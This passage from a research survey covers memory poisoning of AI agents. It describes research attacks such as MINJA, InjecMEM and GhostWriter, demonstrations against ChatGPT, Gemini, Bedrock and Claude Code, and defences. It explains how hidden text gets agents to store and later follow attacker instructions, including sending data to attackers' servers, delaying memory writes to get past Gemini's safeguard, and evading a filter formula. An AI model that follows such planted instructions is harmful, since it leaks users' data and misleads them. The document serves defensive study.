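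Many systems also search by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and combine the results. Poison can then be retrieved if it matches either the wording or the meaning of the query. Some memories reach the model without being found by a search. Letta, for example, puts a block of core memory into every session, and Memora follows links from the facts it finds to the conversations they came from. In one run that Yang and colleagues traced, Memora's search missed the poisoned conversation but found a harmless fact linked to it, and Memora retrieved the conversation through that link.

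### From document stores to agent memories

Research on poisoned retrieval began with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model consults a collection of documents before answering. *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou, Geng and colleagues released in February 2024, treats the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker searches for texts that lead the model to give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) put the attack's success rate at close to 90% with a handful of added texts.

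AgentPoison, which Chen, Xiang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, extended the idea to agents. The attacker adds poisoned examples directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base and searches for a trigger phrase. When a user's request contains that phrase, the agent retrieves the examples and imitates them.

Other attacks on document collections needed fewer texts than PoisonedRAG. Phantom (2024) used one document and a trigger, and CorruptRAG (2025) used one text and no trigger. Other work added documents that made the model refuse to answer certain questions. With MINJA, attackers no longer needed to edit an agent's store directly.

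In one respect, an agent's memory is harder to attack than a document collection. The collection changes little between the attack and the question, but the agent keeps adding records to its memory, and the poison may end up anywhere in a long prompt, among text the attacker has never seen.

### One message with two jobs

In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for these conditions that needs only one message. One part of the message, the anchor, gets the record retrieved. It names a subject, such as health, and lists words and questions that often come up in it, which places the record near the middle of the subject. The other part, the command, is a short string of tokens that makes the model give a fixed answer chosen by the attacker.

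To find the command, the attacker needs white-box access to the language model, but not to the memory system. A program uses the model's gradients to propose replacement tokens and keeps the string that makes the chosen answer most likely on average across 13 artificial prompts. The prompts are between 372 and 1,958 words long, with the command inserted at different positions. Three existing methods, including one that optimises a string for a single fixed prompt, never produced the chosen answer in these tests. The new command produced it in 76.6% of cases where the agent had retrieved the record.

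The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B with MemoryOS, a memory system that groups older exchanges by topic. Tian and colleagues filled the memory with conversations from 19 fields, injected one poisoned message about one field, and then kept adding conversations about the others. The table shows how often questions about the target field retrieved the poisoned message, averaged over the fields.

| Anchor | First question | First 10 questions | First 50 questions |
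|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraph on the subject | 58.1% | 25.2% | 8.8% |
| Anchor covering the whole subject | 61.4% | 42.6% | 35.4% |

The later columns understate the difference because they include the earlier questions. Subtracting those gives retrieval rates for questions 11 to 50 of about 34% for the broad anchor and about 5% for the ordinary paragraph. Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to a growing number of records on the subject, although the conversations they added were about other subjects. If the system saved the test questions, those may have been the competing records. In a live system where people keep discussing the target subject, retrieval would probably fall faster.

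Overall, the retrieval rate was 46.5% and the success rate from start to finish was 35.6%. The 46.5% equals the mean of the three figures in the table's last row, so it gives the first question as much weight as the first fifty together. With the 50-question retrieval rate and the same 76.6% success rate after retrieval, overall success would be about 27%. On MemGPT, another memory system, the retrieval rate was 37.2% and overall success was 18.1%.

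How well the command works depends closely on the model it was optimised on. One optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen worked 78.4% of the time on that model and 75.6% on a fine-tuned copy, but never on the 3- or 14-billion versions. Optimising on two sizes at once raised the rates on those versions to 36.8% and 64.2%. An attacker who doesn't know which family of models the agent uses could join several commands together. A string of three worked on Qwen, Mistral and Llama models between 66% and 78% of the time. The attack also assumes that the memory keeps the original text. Tian and colleagues didn't test systems that rewrite messages heavily before storing them, and paraphrasing would probably break a command that relies on exact tokens unless the attacker can allow for it.

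### Instructions that wait for an occasion

An agent can retrieve a poisoned instruction and still do nothing if the current task gives it no opportunity to act. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested 29 model endpoints (hosted versions of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) in four separate sessions. In the first, the agent read a forged compliance notice saying that all outgoing email must also go to an outside address. In the fourth, after two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update. Because that request directs the agent to its memory, the experiment mainly measures whether agents store the instruction and act on it, not whether they retrieve it.

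Seven endpoints sent email to the attacker's address in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so less often. These rates didn't follow the order of release. GPT-5 sent the email in one of ten runs, and its successor GPT-5.1 sent it in all ten. Three endpoints usually stored the address but never sent anything to it, so Leong ran a follow-up in which the user supplied the project news and asked the agent to send the email.

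| Model | Address in memory, draft test | Sent to attacker, asked for a draft | Sent to attacker, asked to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

GPT-5.4 had looked safe in the draft test because it sent no email. Leong's follow-up changed both the missing content and the request to send, so it can't separate their effects. It does show that a harmless result on one task is poor evidence that the model will be safe on another.

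The wording of the stored record also affected whether models acted on it. In the follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent email to the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where memory held a plain instruction to forward it. They did so in none of the 23 runs where memory held a warning, a note to verify the address first, or no record of the address. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 occasionally stored the address too, but always inside a security warning. A test that searches memory for the attacker's address would count such a warning as a successful injection, even though the warning may protect the user.

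A fault in the test software can also make a model look resistant. In an earlier version of the experiment, the memory tool saved a label and discarded the rule. GPT-5.1 sent data to the attacker in none of ten runs with that fault and in all ten without it. Leong withdrew the affected results and repeated the tests on all 29 endpoints.

### The same poison in five memory systems

Yang and colleagues measured all three steps over longer periods. After planting a malicious instruction in an agent's first session, they gave the agent ordinary tasks, such as managing a calendar or paying bills. The attacker's aims included getting the agent to email a stranger, transfer $10 or recommend a particular hotel. The table covers 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions with GPT-5.6 Luna, and each sequence stayed within one kind of work.

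| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved poison | Followed when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
| Graphiti (facts in a graph) | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 24.73% |
| Letta (core memory and archives) | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
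| Memora (linked facts and conversations) | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |

The third percentage in each row is the product of the first two. The retrieval percentages already include sequences in which the agent stored nothing, so multiplying by the storage rate as well would count those failures twice.

Graphiti stored the poison almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. It saves whole conversations, but a search returns only short facts about how things are related. In one banking run, the stored conversation contained the exact instruction, but the returned facts left it out. The last two columns show that poison in A-MEM affected some of the tasks in many sequences, while poison in Letta affected few sequences but apparently most of the tasks in them.

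The researchers then had a language model revise the poison for each memory system, using results from a separate set of practice tasks. With Letta, retrieval rose only from 64.88% to 72.21%, but the agent followed the retrieved poison 64.06% of the time, up from 23.59%. The share of later tasks affected tripled to 46.26%. Testing only the unrevised poison would have greatly underestimated Letta's vulnerability.

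The revised text worked very differently on other models. GLM-5.3-Flash with Letta retrieved the poison in every later task and followed it in 15.09% of them. GPT-5.4-mini with Graphiti followed the instruction in 50.54% of the sessions where it first appeared, but in only 0.28% of later tasks. A conventional prompt-injection test measures the 50.54%, which is almost useless for predicting the later risk.

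When the sequences mixed different kinds of tasks, poison did less damage in tasks unlike those it was written for, mainly because the agent was less likely to follow it once it was retrieved. A-MEM retrieved poison in 82% of tasks of the intended kind, and the agent followed it in 27% of those retrievals. In other tasks, A-MEM retrieved it 66% of the time, and the agent followed it in 5% of retrievals. An instruction about bank transfers may be retrieved while the agent is booking a hotel, but it is seldom relevant to the booking.

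### Past solutions that teach the wrong lesson

An agent that saves its own solved tasks can be poisoned by an example that contains no instruction, because it treats past successes as something to copy. If it follows a bad example and the task still counts as successful, it saves the new solution too.

Srivastava and He tested this on a GPT-4o agent in MetaGPT, a framework for software work. The attacker supplied a documentation file containing code that built a memory store when the agent ran it. The store held 100 sensible records and 10 that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed. The attacker labelled the shortcuts as validated and safe. For each request, the agent retrieved the top three records from a search by meaning and the top three from a search by shared words.

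Poisoned records made up 9% of the store but 48% of what the agent retrieved over 12 ordinary requests (23 of 48 records), partly because they only had to rank highly in one of the two searches. Srivastava and He don't report how often the agent then used the shortcuts, so the experiment measures only retrieval. The attacker also wrote the 100 sensible records that the poisoned ones were ranked against. And an agent that runs code from an untrusted file is already exposed to more direct attacks.

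The shortcuts in that experiment were bad advice almost anywhere. *OEP* (2026) describes a subtler attack, in which every stored experience is correct for the task it came from but harmful when the agent applies it elsewhere. For example, an agent working on a shop's accounts might learn to replace missing sales figures with zero, which is right if the shop was closed on those days. If it later does the same with missing blood-pressure readings, the data will wrongly show patients with a blood pressure of zero. Someone checking the original record would find nothing wrong, because it lacks only a statement of where the method applies.

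This attack relies on agents repeating what they retrieve, which makes them more efficient when tasks are alike. Leong cites a 59% success rate for *OEP* on reasoning tasks with GPT-4o but doesn't give the denominator, so it's unclear which stage of the attack the figure measures. Even without an attacker, an agent can draw too broad a lesson from its own work. An attacker only has to choose tasks that make this more likely.

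### What prolongs the effect and what ends it

Poison can outlast its original entry by producing copies. If an agent retrieves a false rule about forwarding invoices, follows it, and saves a record of the session, that record describes the forwarding as something the agent did. A later search may find the record even if someone has deleted the original entry. When Yang and colleagues tested unrevised poison, agents retrieved at least one such copy in 18% to 40% of the tasks where they retrieved any poison, depending on the memory system. With revised poison, they did so in 37% to 63%. The software left retrieved memories out of the session record, so these copies came from what the agent said and did. A system that saves its whole prompt would also copy the poison directly.

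Let $d$ be the share of poisoned entries that disappear between sessions and $c$ the average number of new copies per entry. The number of entries then changes by

$$N_{t+1}=(1-d+c)\,N_t$$

With $d=0.10$ and no copying, about 12% of the entries remain after 20 sessions. If $c=0.05$, about 36% remain, and if $c=0.15$, the number grows to 2.7 times its starting value. Growth can't continue indefinitely, because only retrieved entries produce copies and each search returns a limited number of items. An expiry date offers little protection if every copy gets a new one. With a 30-day limit, a copy made on day 29 lasts until day 59.

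*Zombie Agents* (2026) bases an attack on this copying. The poison leads the agent to write it into memory again, so memory updates that might have removed the poison renew it instead. Removing duplicates should weaken the attack when the copies are identical or nearly so, because the poison would then take up one place in the search results instead of several. It should help less when the agent describes the same behaviour in new words each time, since the system then has to recognise that different texts mean the same thing. Poison can also last without copies. In the unrevised tests by Yang and colleagues, 60% to 82% of the tasks that retrieved poison retrieved only the original entry.

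When a system merges a false entry with a similar true one, it may detect the conflict and drop the false statement, or it may produce a single trusted record that contains both. Yang and colleagues count the second outcome as spread, because an entry that was harmless before now carries the poison. Repeated rewriting usually weakens the poison. If each rewrite keeps the harmful meaning 90% of the time, that meaning has about a 35% chance of surviving ten rewrites. A short, plausible preference will survive more often than a long instruction containing an exact address.

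True memories compete with poisoned memories for places in the search results. To measure this, Yang and colleagues ran sequences of mixed tasks twice, once with an empty memory and once after about 48 ordinary conversations.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved poison: empty / filled | Later tasks affected: empty / filled | Sequences affected: empty / filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% / 37.98% | 8.24% / 4.66% | 46.77% / 31.45% |
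| Graphiti | 13.17% / 5.32% | 2.73% / 1.54% | 25.00% / 12.90% |
| Letta | 55.66% / 7.94% | 14.29% / 0% | 37.90% / 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% / 19.38% | 6.43% / 2.58% | 32.26% / 21.77% |
| Memora | 74.42% / 44.18% | 8.44% / 5.32% | 60.48% / 45.16% |

With earlier conversations already in memory, Letta went from having the most affected tasks to having none. When it started with an empty memory, poison still affected about 15% of its tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack, because poison that reached its core memory appeared every time. Existing memories may have kept the poison out of core memory. For the other systems, the earlier conversations mainly reduced retrieval. The agent followed retrieved poison about as often as before, or somewhat more often with Graphiti. Poison still affected 45% of Memora's sequences, so a well-used memory offers only partial protection.

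Deleting the poisoned entry may not be enough if its source is still available. When Leong removed the memory-recall tool for the last session, GPT-5.1 searched the document store, found the forged notice again and sent the email in 74 of 99 runs. In another of Leong's experiments, several models saved the forwarding rule and the attacker's address as separate entries, so deleting the rule would have left the address behind.

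### How a shared store reaches other people

An attacker has to get poison written once for each victim when memories are separate, but only once when users share a store. Suppose 200 employees share an assistant and each makes one related request a week. With the probabilities used at the start of this section, the attacker has a 95% chance of planting the entry. Once planted, the entry causes harm in about 42 requests a week ($200\times0.30\times0.70$). The attacker doesn't need to know who those employees are or when they will ask. The copies each session leaves go into the same store, so a victim's own work can keep the poison available to colleagues.

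Researchers have measured parts of this process but seldom all of it. The MINJA experiments came closest, because the attacker's records changed the answers to questions that stood in for another user's. In Srivastava and He's work, later sessions load the poisoned store from a shared location, but they leave studying the spread from one agent to another for future work.

Two models that each look safe when tested separately can also be unsafe when they share a memory store. One may save an instruction that it never carries out in its own tasks, while the other rarely reads outside documents but acts on whatever is in memory. Leong infers this risk from the behaviour of individual models, such as GPT-5.4 in the draft test and GPT-5.1. An earlier trial with pairs of models can't confirm it because the trial took place before the memory fault was fixed, and Leong has not repeated it.

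## Demonstrations and cases in deployed products

Most success rates for memory poisoning come from agents that researchers set up for testing. Evidence about products in everyday use consists mainly of single cases, which are easy to overinterpret. In a demonstration, researchers poison a system they control or their own account on a public service. In an attempt, somebody with something to gain puts poisoned input where other people's assistants may take it in. To confirm a harm, an investigator has to show that the input changed the system's state and that somebody lost something because of what the system did later, which has not been shown even in the Tay case.

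### ChatGPT's memory (2024)

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users in early September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). That May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. OpenAI classified the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue and closed his report.

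In June he sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration, which used the ChatGPT app for macOS. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains the steps. The user asks ChatGPT to read a document or website that contains hidden instructions. ChatGPT then saves an instruction in its long-term memory to send every later message and reply to the attacker's server. To send the text, ChatGPT adds it to the web address of an image on that server, which the app requests when it loads the image. The image can be invisible, and any new conversations the user starts leak as well.

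Rehberger had reported the leak in April 2023, before the memory feature existed. That December, OpenAI added a check on whether an address was safe to display. The check protected the web version, but the macOS and Android apps came out in 2024 with the same weakness. The memory feature made the leak worse, since one successful write to memory now exposed every later conversation.

OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, 17 months after the first report. The fix blocked the route used to send data out, but as Rehberger pointed out when he published the attack, it did not stop untrusted pages from writing to memory. A page could still plant false information that caused harm without any data leaving the app. Pulipaka and colleagues were still able to plant false memories in ChatGPT in 2026.

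Rehberger's first version of the hidden text stopped working in July 2024, and he had to find another. His demonstration therefore shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked on other people.

### Gemini's memory (2025)

Google had already given Gemini some protection when Rehberger tried to poison its memory. Gemini generally didn't use sensitive tools, apparently including the one that saves memories, while it was processing outside content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got around this by delaying the save until he replied to Gemini. He uploaded a document and asked for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document made Gemini include in the summary a request to save certain facts if the user gave a common reply. When Rehberger gave that reply, Gemini acted as if he had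 asked it to save them.

Gemini stored that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat, and it used the false age when he asked how old he was. The attack required the user to upload the document and continue the conversation. Both "yes" and "no" were among the replies that triggered the write, so a user who declined Gemini's offer of more information would have triggered it too. An attentive user could have caught the attack, because the request appeared in the summary and Gemini displayed a notice whenever it saved a memory.

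Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the delaying technique. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. It had not fixed the problem when he published his findings, but it did not rule out a fix. Techzine reports that Google had dealt with an earlier data leak by restricting how Gemini displays links, and took no further steps against delayed tool use when it knew of no other way to get the data out. Like OpenAI, Google had blocked one harmful result but not the underlying method.

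The low rating makes more sense for a false age than for a false contact at the user's bank. The delay also matters because the same technique got more poisoned content into memory in tests by Dash and colleagues.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists this work in its AI incident monitor as *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). The headline suggests that criminals had used the attack, but the summary correctly describes a demonstration by researchers. A count of attacks based on the headlines in such a database will therefore include some demonstrations.

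### A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock (2025)

In October 2025, researchers at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked an AI assistant's automatically generated memory. *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes the travel assistant they built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developing agents. The assistant could book and cancel trips and read websites. At the end of each session, a language model summarised the conversation, and the service added the summary to the assistant's system prompt in later sessions.

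The attacker persuades the victim to give the assistant a link. The linked page looks like an ordinary travel guide but contains invisible text aimed at the model that summarizes the session. That model receives the page as part of the session record and mistakes the text for its own instructions. Nothing unusual appears in the conversation, because the text has no effect until the session ends. The model then writes the attacker's instructions into the summary under an invented topic.

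In the demonstration, the victim returned several days later to book a trip. The assistant made the booking correctly but also sent the details to the attacker's server, using the tool it normally used to read websites. A developer can set the service to keep summaries for up to 365 days, so one visit to the page could affect a year of bookings. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack affected only the person who had supplied the link.

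Amazon said developers could easily prevent the attack by turning on protections that the service already offered, including a check on users' input and Guardrails, a filter against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agreed that the platform had no vulnerability. But the researchers had left Guardrails off, so their demonstration doesn't show how well it would have worked against an attacker who knew about it. The demonstration does prove that an attacker can poison a badly protected agent on a real service through a single link. It is not known how many of Amazon's customers run agents with the same settings.

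### MemoryTrap in Claude Code (2026)

Researchers at Cisco demonstrated MemoryTrap, an attack on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The user asks the agent to set up a software project that someone else has published. Claude Code offers to install the missing packages, and the user approves. Such packages can run a script during installation, and here the script overwrites the agent's memory files for every project on the computer. It also changes the global settings so that a program adds the attacker's text to every request. The script turns automatic memory back on each time the user starts Claude Code, so switching it off wouldn't help.

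The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into its system prompt. The researchers planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it. They then planted false security rules and asked where to keep an API key, a password that one program uses to access another. Claude Code recommended writing the key directly into the project's shared code, advised against the usual safe alternatives and gave no warning.

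Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by one of the Cisco researchers, calls this "the right fix for the path we found". The change gives poisoned memories less authority, but an installation script can still edit the files. Anthropic told Cisco that it allows this on purpose. It fully trusts the computer's user and any script the user runs, and holds users responsible for checking the packages they install.

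MemoryTrap is a borderline case of runtime poisoning, because the script wrote to the memory files itself instead of getting the agent to save something. A script with that much access could also have stolen the user's files. Writing to memory let the attack persist in a form that looked like advice, so a developer who deleted the malicious project would have kept receiving bad recommendations in all their other projects.

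In an April 2026 Help Net Security interview, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco warns that a poisoned memory could also pass to other users and agents. Cisco's published test showed only that the effect spread between projects and sessions on one computer.

### Companies that write themselves into memory

The clearest evidence of use outside the laboratory concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. Some came from "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking such a button opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

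Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts tried to save entire passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a ready-made package called CiteMET. Promoters advertise these tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A company can add such a button to its website about as easily as any other plugin.

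These figures count prompts that companies had written. They say much less about what happened afterwards.

| Step | Evidence in Microsoft's report |
|---|---|
| A company publishes a link with a memory instruction | 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies |
| Somebody clicks the link | A search that administrators can run on their own records, but no count |
| The assistant saves the instruction | An example with a fictional website, and a statement that results varied by assistant and over time |
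| The saved instruction changes a later recommendation | Invented examples, such as a finance director who signs a contract with the wrong supplier |

Microsoft adds that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours in Copilot, its own assistant. The report therefore documents real attempts without showing that any particular one succeeded.

The count of 31 companies is also a poor guide to how common the practice is. According to Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), the researchers came across the practice while investigating prompt injection, so they weren't taking a representative sample. They would probably have missed a button that nobody shared by email. Nor does the number of prompts show how many people were affected, since 50 distinct prompts could have reached millions of people or a few hundred. The count is even less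 reliable in secondhand accounts such as OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which puts the number of companies at over 50, apparently confusing companies with prompts.

Links of this kind avoid one obstacle that Rehberger faced with Gemini. His instructions arrived in a document, which Gemini handled with some caution. The link fills in the request where the user normally types, so an assistant that gives user input more trust than outside text is less likely to reject it. By clicking the link, the user agrees only to a summary.

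### Forcepoint's simulation

In the summer of 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a proof of concept that attracted more attention than its evidence justified. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan imagines an assistant that reads a web page about travel disruption, where hidden text names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake company.

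The accompanying demonstration is a short Python program with no language model. Fixed rules pick certain phrases out of the page and store them. Any question containing a word such as "travel" then retrieves everything in the store, and the unprotected version of the "agent" repeats it to the user. The program always stores, retrieves and follows poison that matches its rules, whereas a real model might fail at any of these steps. Forcepoint describes the example as "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". It shows how the parts of an attack fit together but provides no evidence about how a product behaves.

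Press reports gave this limit less attention. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* presented the work as new research showing that attackers can trick agents. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* added that the technique had already worked on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Other researchers had poisoned the memories of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but Forcepoint's program tested none of these products.

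### Whether attackers use it

In November, O'Flaherty (2026) reported in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most examples came from researchers. Her source was David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia. Nine months earlier, Microsoft had called the practice it found "already widespread".

Both can be right, because they are probably describing different people. A threat intelligence team looks for criminals and spies, while Microsoft found businesses trying to promote themselves. Their standards of evidence also differ. Microsoft could count a prompt as soon as a company published it, whereas investigators usually notice an attack after it has done some damage. Criminals may also have little need for the technique so far, because persuading somebody to open a malicious file works faster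 than planting a false memory and waiting for the user to ask the right question.

None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost money or data to a real attacker through a poisoned memory. This is limited evidence of safety, because such a loss would be hard to recognise. If an assistant recommended an expensive supplier, for example, an investigator trying to trace this to a poisoned memory would need the saved entry, a record of where it came from, and some idea of what the assistant would have recommended without it. The user normally has only the recommendation. The entry may be gone if the user has cleared the assistant's memory, as Microsoft advises people to do after clicking a suspicious link.

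The companies that run the assistants are better placed to check how often a click on one of these links led to a saved memory, and whether users with that memory received different recommendations. Microsoft's report includes no such comparison, even for Copilot. Businesses that build private agents have even less reason to publish what they find.

All of these cases involve stored text, partly because outsiders can see it. Rehberger could open a settings page and record a false memory. If a fraud detector starts blocking a customer's payments, the customer can't inspect its thresholds or weights, and wouldn't know whether somebody had poisoned it or the operator had trained it badly.

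## Protecting stored memory

A stored memory is a separate piece of text, so an operator has several chances to stop a poisoned one between its arrival and its use. For example, an attacker might send an email falsely claiming that a colleague has a new address. The operator can decide whether emails can add to memory at all, inspect the claim, record its origin and limit who can read it. When a later request retrieves the claim, the system can check it again and refuse to send anything to an address that only an outsider has supplied.

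OWASP recommends controls at most of these points. It advises treating an agent's memory as untrusted input, even though the agent wrote it. The system should record each write's source, writer, time and partition (the section of the store that holds the entry). It should check stored content before the agent uses it, and reject or quarantine whatever fails. Each agent and session should have access only to the partitions it needs, and developers should review the agent's context between tasks and clear it where appropriate. OWASP also recommends protecting stored plans and templates, and keeping an immutable log of memory changes to help with recovery.

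### Permission to write

The simplest rule lets an agent save something only when the user asks for it in their own message. Ordinary program code has to enforce this, because a model can mistake a sentence in an email for a request from the user. The rule stops documents from telling the agent to remember something, and it stops the agent from saving plausible falsehoods on its own initiative. It doesn't stop the advertising links that Microsoft found, because they fill in the user's request, or MINJA, because the attacker is an ordinary user with permission to write. The rule also removes much of the benefit of a memory, since the assistant can't learn from an email that a deadline has moved.

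A system can enforce write permission with a cryptographic tag. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) describes a server that computes a tag for each entry from its content, session, time and a secret key. At retrieval, the system ignores entries without a valid tag. This defense reduced the success rate of attacks that insert entries directly into the database from 93–100% to zero. But the server also tags whatever the agent saves in normal use, so attacks that went through the agent still succeeded 93–100% of the time. The paper calls the database attack "MINJA-style", which is misleading because MINJA plants its records through the agent, so the server would tag them.

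### An attack by email and a defence that inspects it

Most controls have to handle text that arrives legitimately and looks harmless. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied this problem in personal assistants that read a user's email and calendar. In their attack, GhostWriter, the attacker only has to send an email or a calendar invitation. The attacker has no access to the assistant, its memory or the user's account, but may be a colleague or supplier who knows the names of people and projects.

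To make the assistant likely to retrieve the poisoned text later, the attacker sorts a public collection of emails by topic and picks the topic closest to the request they expect, such as "send an email to the client". They measure the text's average similarity to the emails on that topic and rewrite it until the average is high enough. The attacker uses a different embedding model from the assistants', so they don't need to know how the victim's search works.

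Torres and colleagues tested 16 scenarios five times each on five memory systems, with four language models. Each memory already held a simulated working week. On average, the systems stored about 98% of the poisoned messages. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later requests retrieved the poison about 94% of the time. The average activation rate, which the study describes as how often retrieved poison changed the agent's behaviour, was about 60%. It was lowest, at 28%, for ExpeL with Llama 3.1 8B. ExpeL stores past solutions as examples, and the researchers think agents treat examples as less authoritative than facts.

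Detection depended heavily on wording. The researchers wrote each attack both as a firm instruction and as a polite request or false fact. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to detect prompt injection, caught 85% of the instructions but only 6% of the other versions. Dash and colleagues had found that the same filter caught 42.50% of their own plausible texts, so its performance varies widely even among attacks that contain no obvious command. DataFilter caught none of the GhostWriter messages.

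The proposed defence, AM-Sentry, inspects each item before storage and can inspect it again at retrieval. Its first policy simply asks a language model whether the item will be useful. The second has the model score the item's origin $o$, reliability $r$, type $t$ and usefulness $u$ from 0 to 1. The system then stores the item only if

$$0.6u+0.4r>0.4\quad\text{and}\quad t(1-o)<0.6$$

The second condition is meant to exclude risky items from doubtful sources. Scoring a few typical items with the published guide shows how much the condition lets through.

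| Item | Type $t$ | Origin $o$ | Risk $t(1-o)$ | Below 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction from an untrusted sender | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | No |
| Instruction from a client | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Workflow from an untrusted sender | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Yes |
| New contact details from an untrusted sender | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | Yes |

Contact details never score above 0.1 for risk, whoever sends them. The false address, the study's leading example, will therefore always pass the risk test. Only a low score for usefulness or reliability could keep it out, but an essential item with no reliability still scores 0.6, which is enough to pass.

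The third policy uses a seven-point checklist and rejects any item that scores below 0.6 for safety, where 0 means it could change the agent's behaviour. It combines the other scores and then has a second model look for signs that the item manipulated the first. The table shows how many of the politely worded attacks each policy admitted to memory.

| Policy | Poisoned items admitted |
|---|---|
| A-MAC, an existing filter that judges usefulness only | 84% on average |
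| First policy | About 97% with GPT-5.4-mini, 80% with DeepSeek, nearly all with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Second policy | 71% at best with GPT-5.4-mini, 70–84% with Gemini |
| Third policy | 15% on average with those three models, 77% with Llama |

AM-Sentry's retrieval screen drops memories that are irrelevant to the request, contain instructions from untrusted sources, make unverifiable outside claims or contradict trusted information. When the third policy and this screen were used together, attacks succeeded from start to finish less than 12% of the time on average with the three larger models, and about 20% of the time with Llama. These figures aren't exactly comparable with the 60% activation rate if that rate counts only poison the agent had already retrieved.

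The researchers tested whether the assistants could still do their work under the policies by asking them about the simulated week and giving them tasks based on it. Some questions concerned details that had changed, such as an extended deadline, so a policy that rejected every update would have done badly. With the A-Mem memory system, the stricter settings lowered the word-overlap score for answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for most models, and the choice of tools stayed about as accurate. Llama's performance fell more because it rejected many legitimate items even under the first policy. The tests did not measure how many legitimate memories the policies discarded, and an assistant could lose many without doing worse if no question or task depended on them.

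The attackers also didn't know about AM-Sentry, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in its formulas by intuition. An attacker who knew the second policy could phrase an instruction as a workflow and pass the risk test from an untrusted address. The third policy is harder to evade by relabelling, but it relies on a model to judge whether a claim is dangerous. A true change of address could redirect email just as a false one could.

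### False alarms and asking the user to confirm

OWASP acknowledges that telling legitimate updates from poison at scale "remains difficult". Part of the difficulty is that poisoned writes are probably rare. Suppose one write in 10,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of poisoned writes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For every 10,000 writes, it catches 0.95 poisoned ones on average and flags about 100 harmless ones, or about 105 false alarms for each poisoned write caught.

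An operator might ask the user to confirm flagged items. If the assistant saves ten items a day, the user gets a warning roughly once every ten days, but one for an item that is actually poisoned only about once every three years. By then most people will have learned to click "yes". Even an attentive user might not recognise a poisoned item, since checking whether a colleague has really changed address means calling the colleague.

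Confirmation works better if the system asks the user only about memories that could do serious damage. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 writes concern bank details, passwords or addresses the assistant may send documents to, and the poisoned item is one of them. The same detector would then raise about two false alarms for each poisoned item caught. The system could also drop the detector and ask about all 200, so the same user would get one question every five days. Either way, it would miss poison that only makes the assistant prefer a certain brand, but that usually does less harm than a payment to the wrong account.

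The best time to ask the user about a stored item may be just before the agent acts on it. A question such as "Send the contract to this new address, which came from an email on 3 May?" shows the user where the claim came from and gives them a reason to check it. The system can ask this only if it stored the origin with the item.

### Separate partitions

Giving each user a separate memory stops MINJA but not GhostWriter, because in GhostWriter the victim's own assistant reads the email and saves the claim in the victim's memory.

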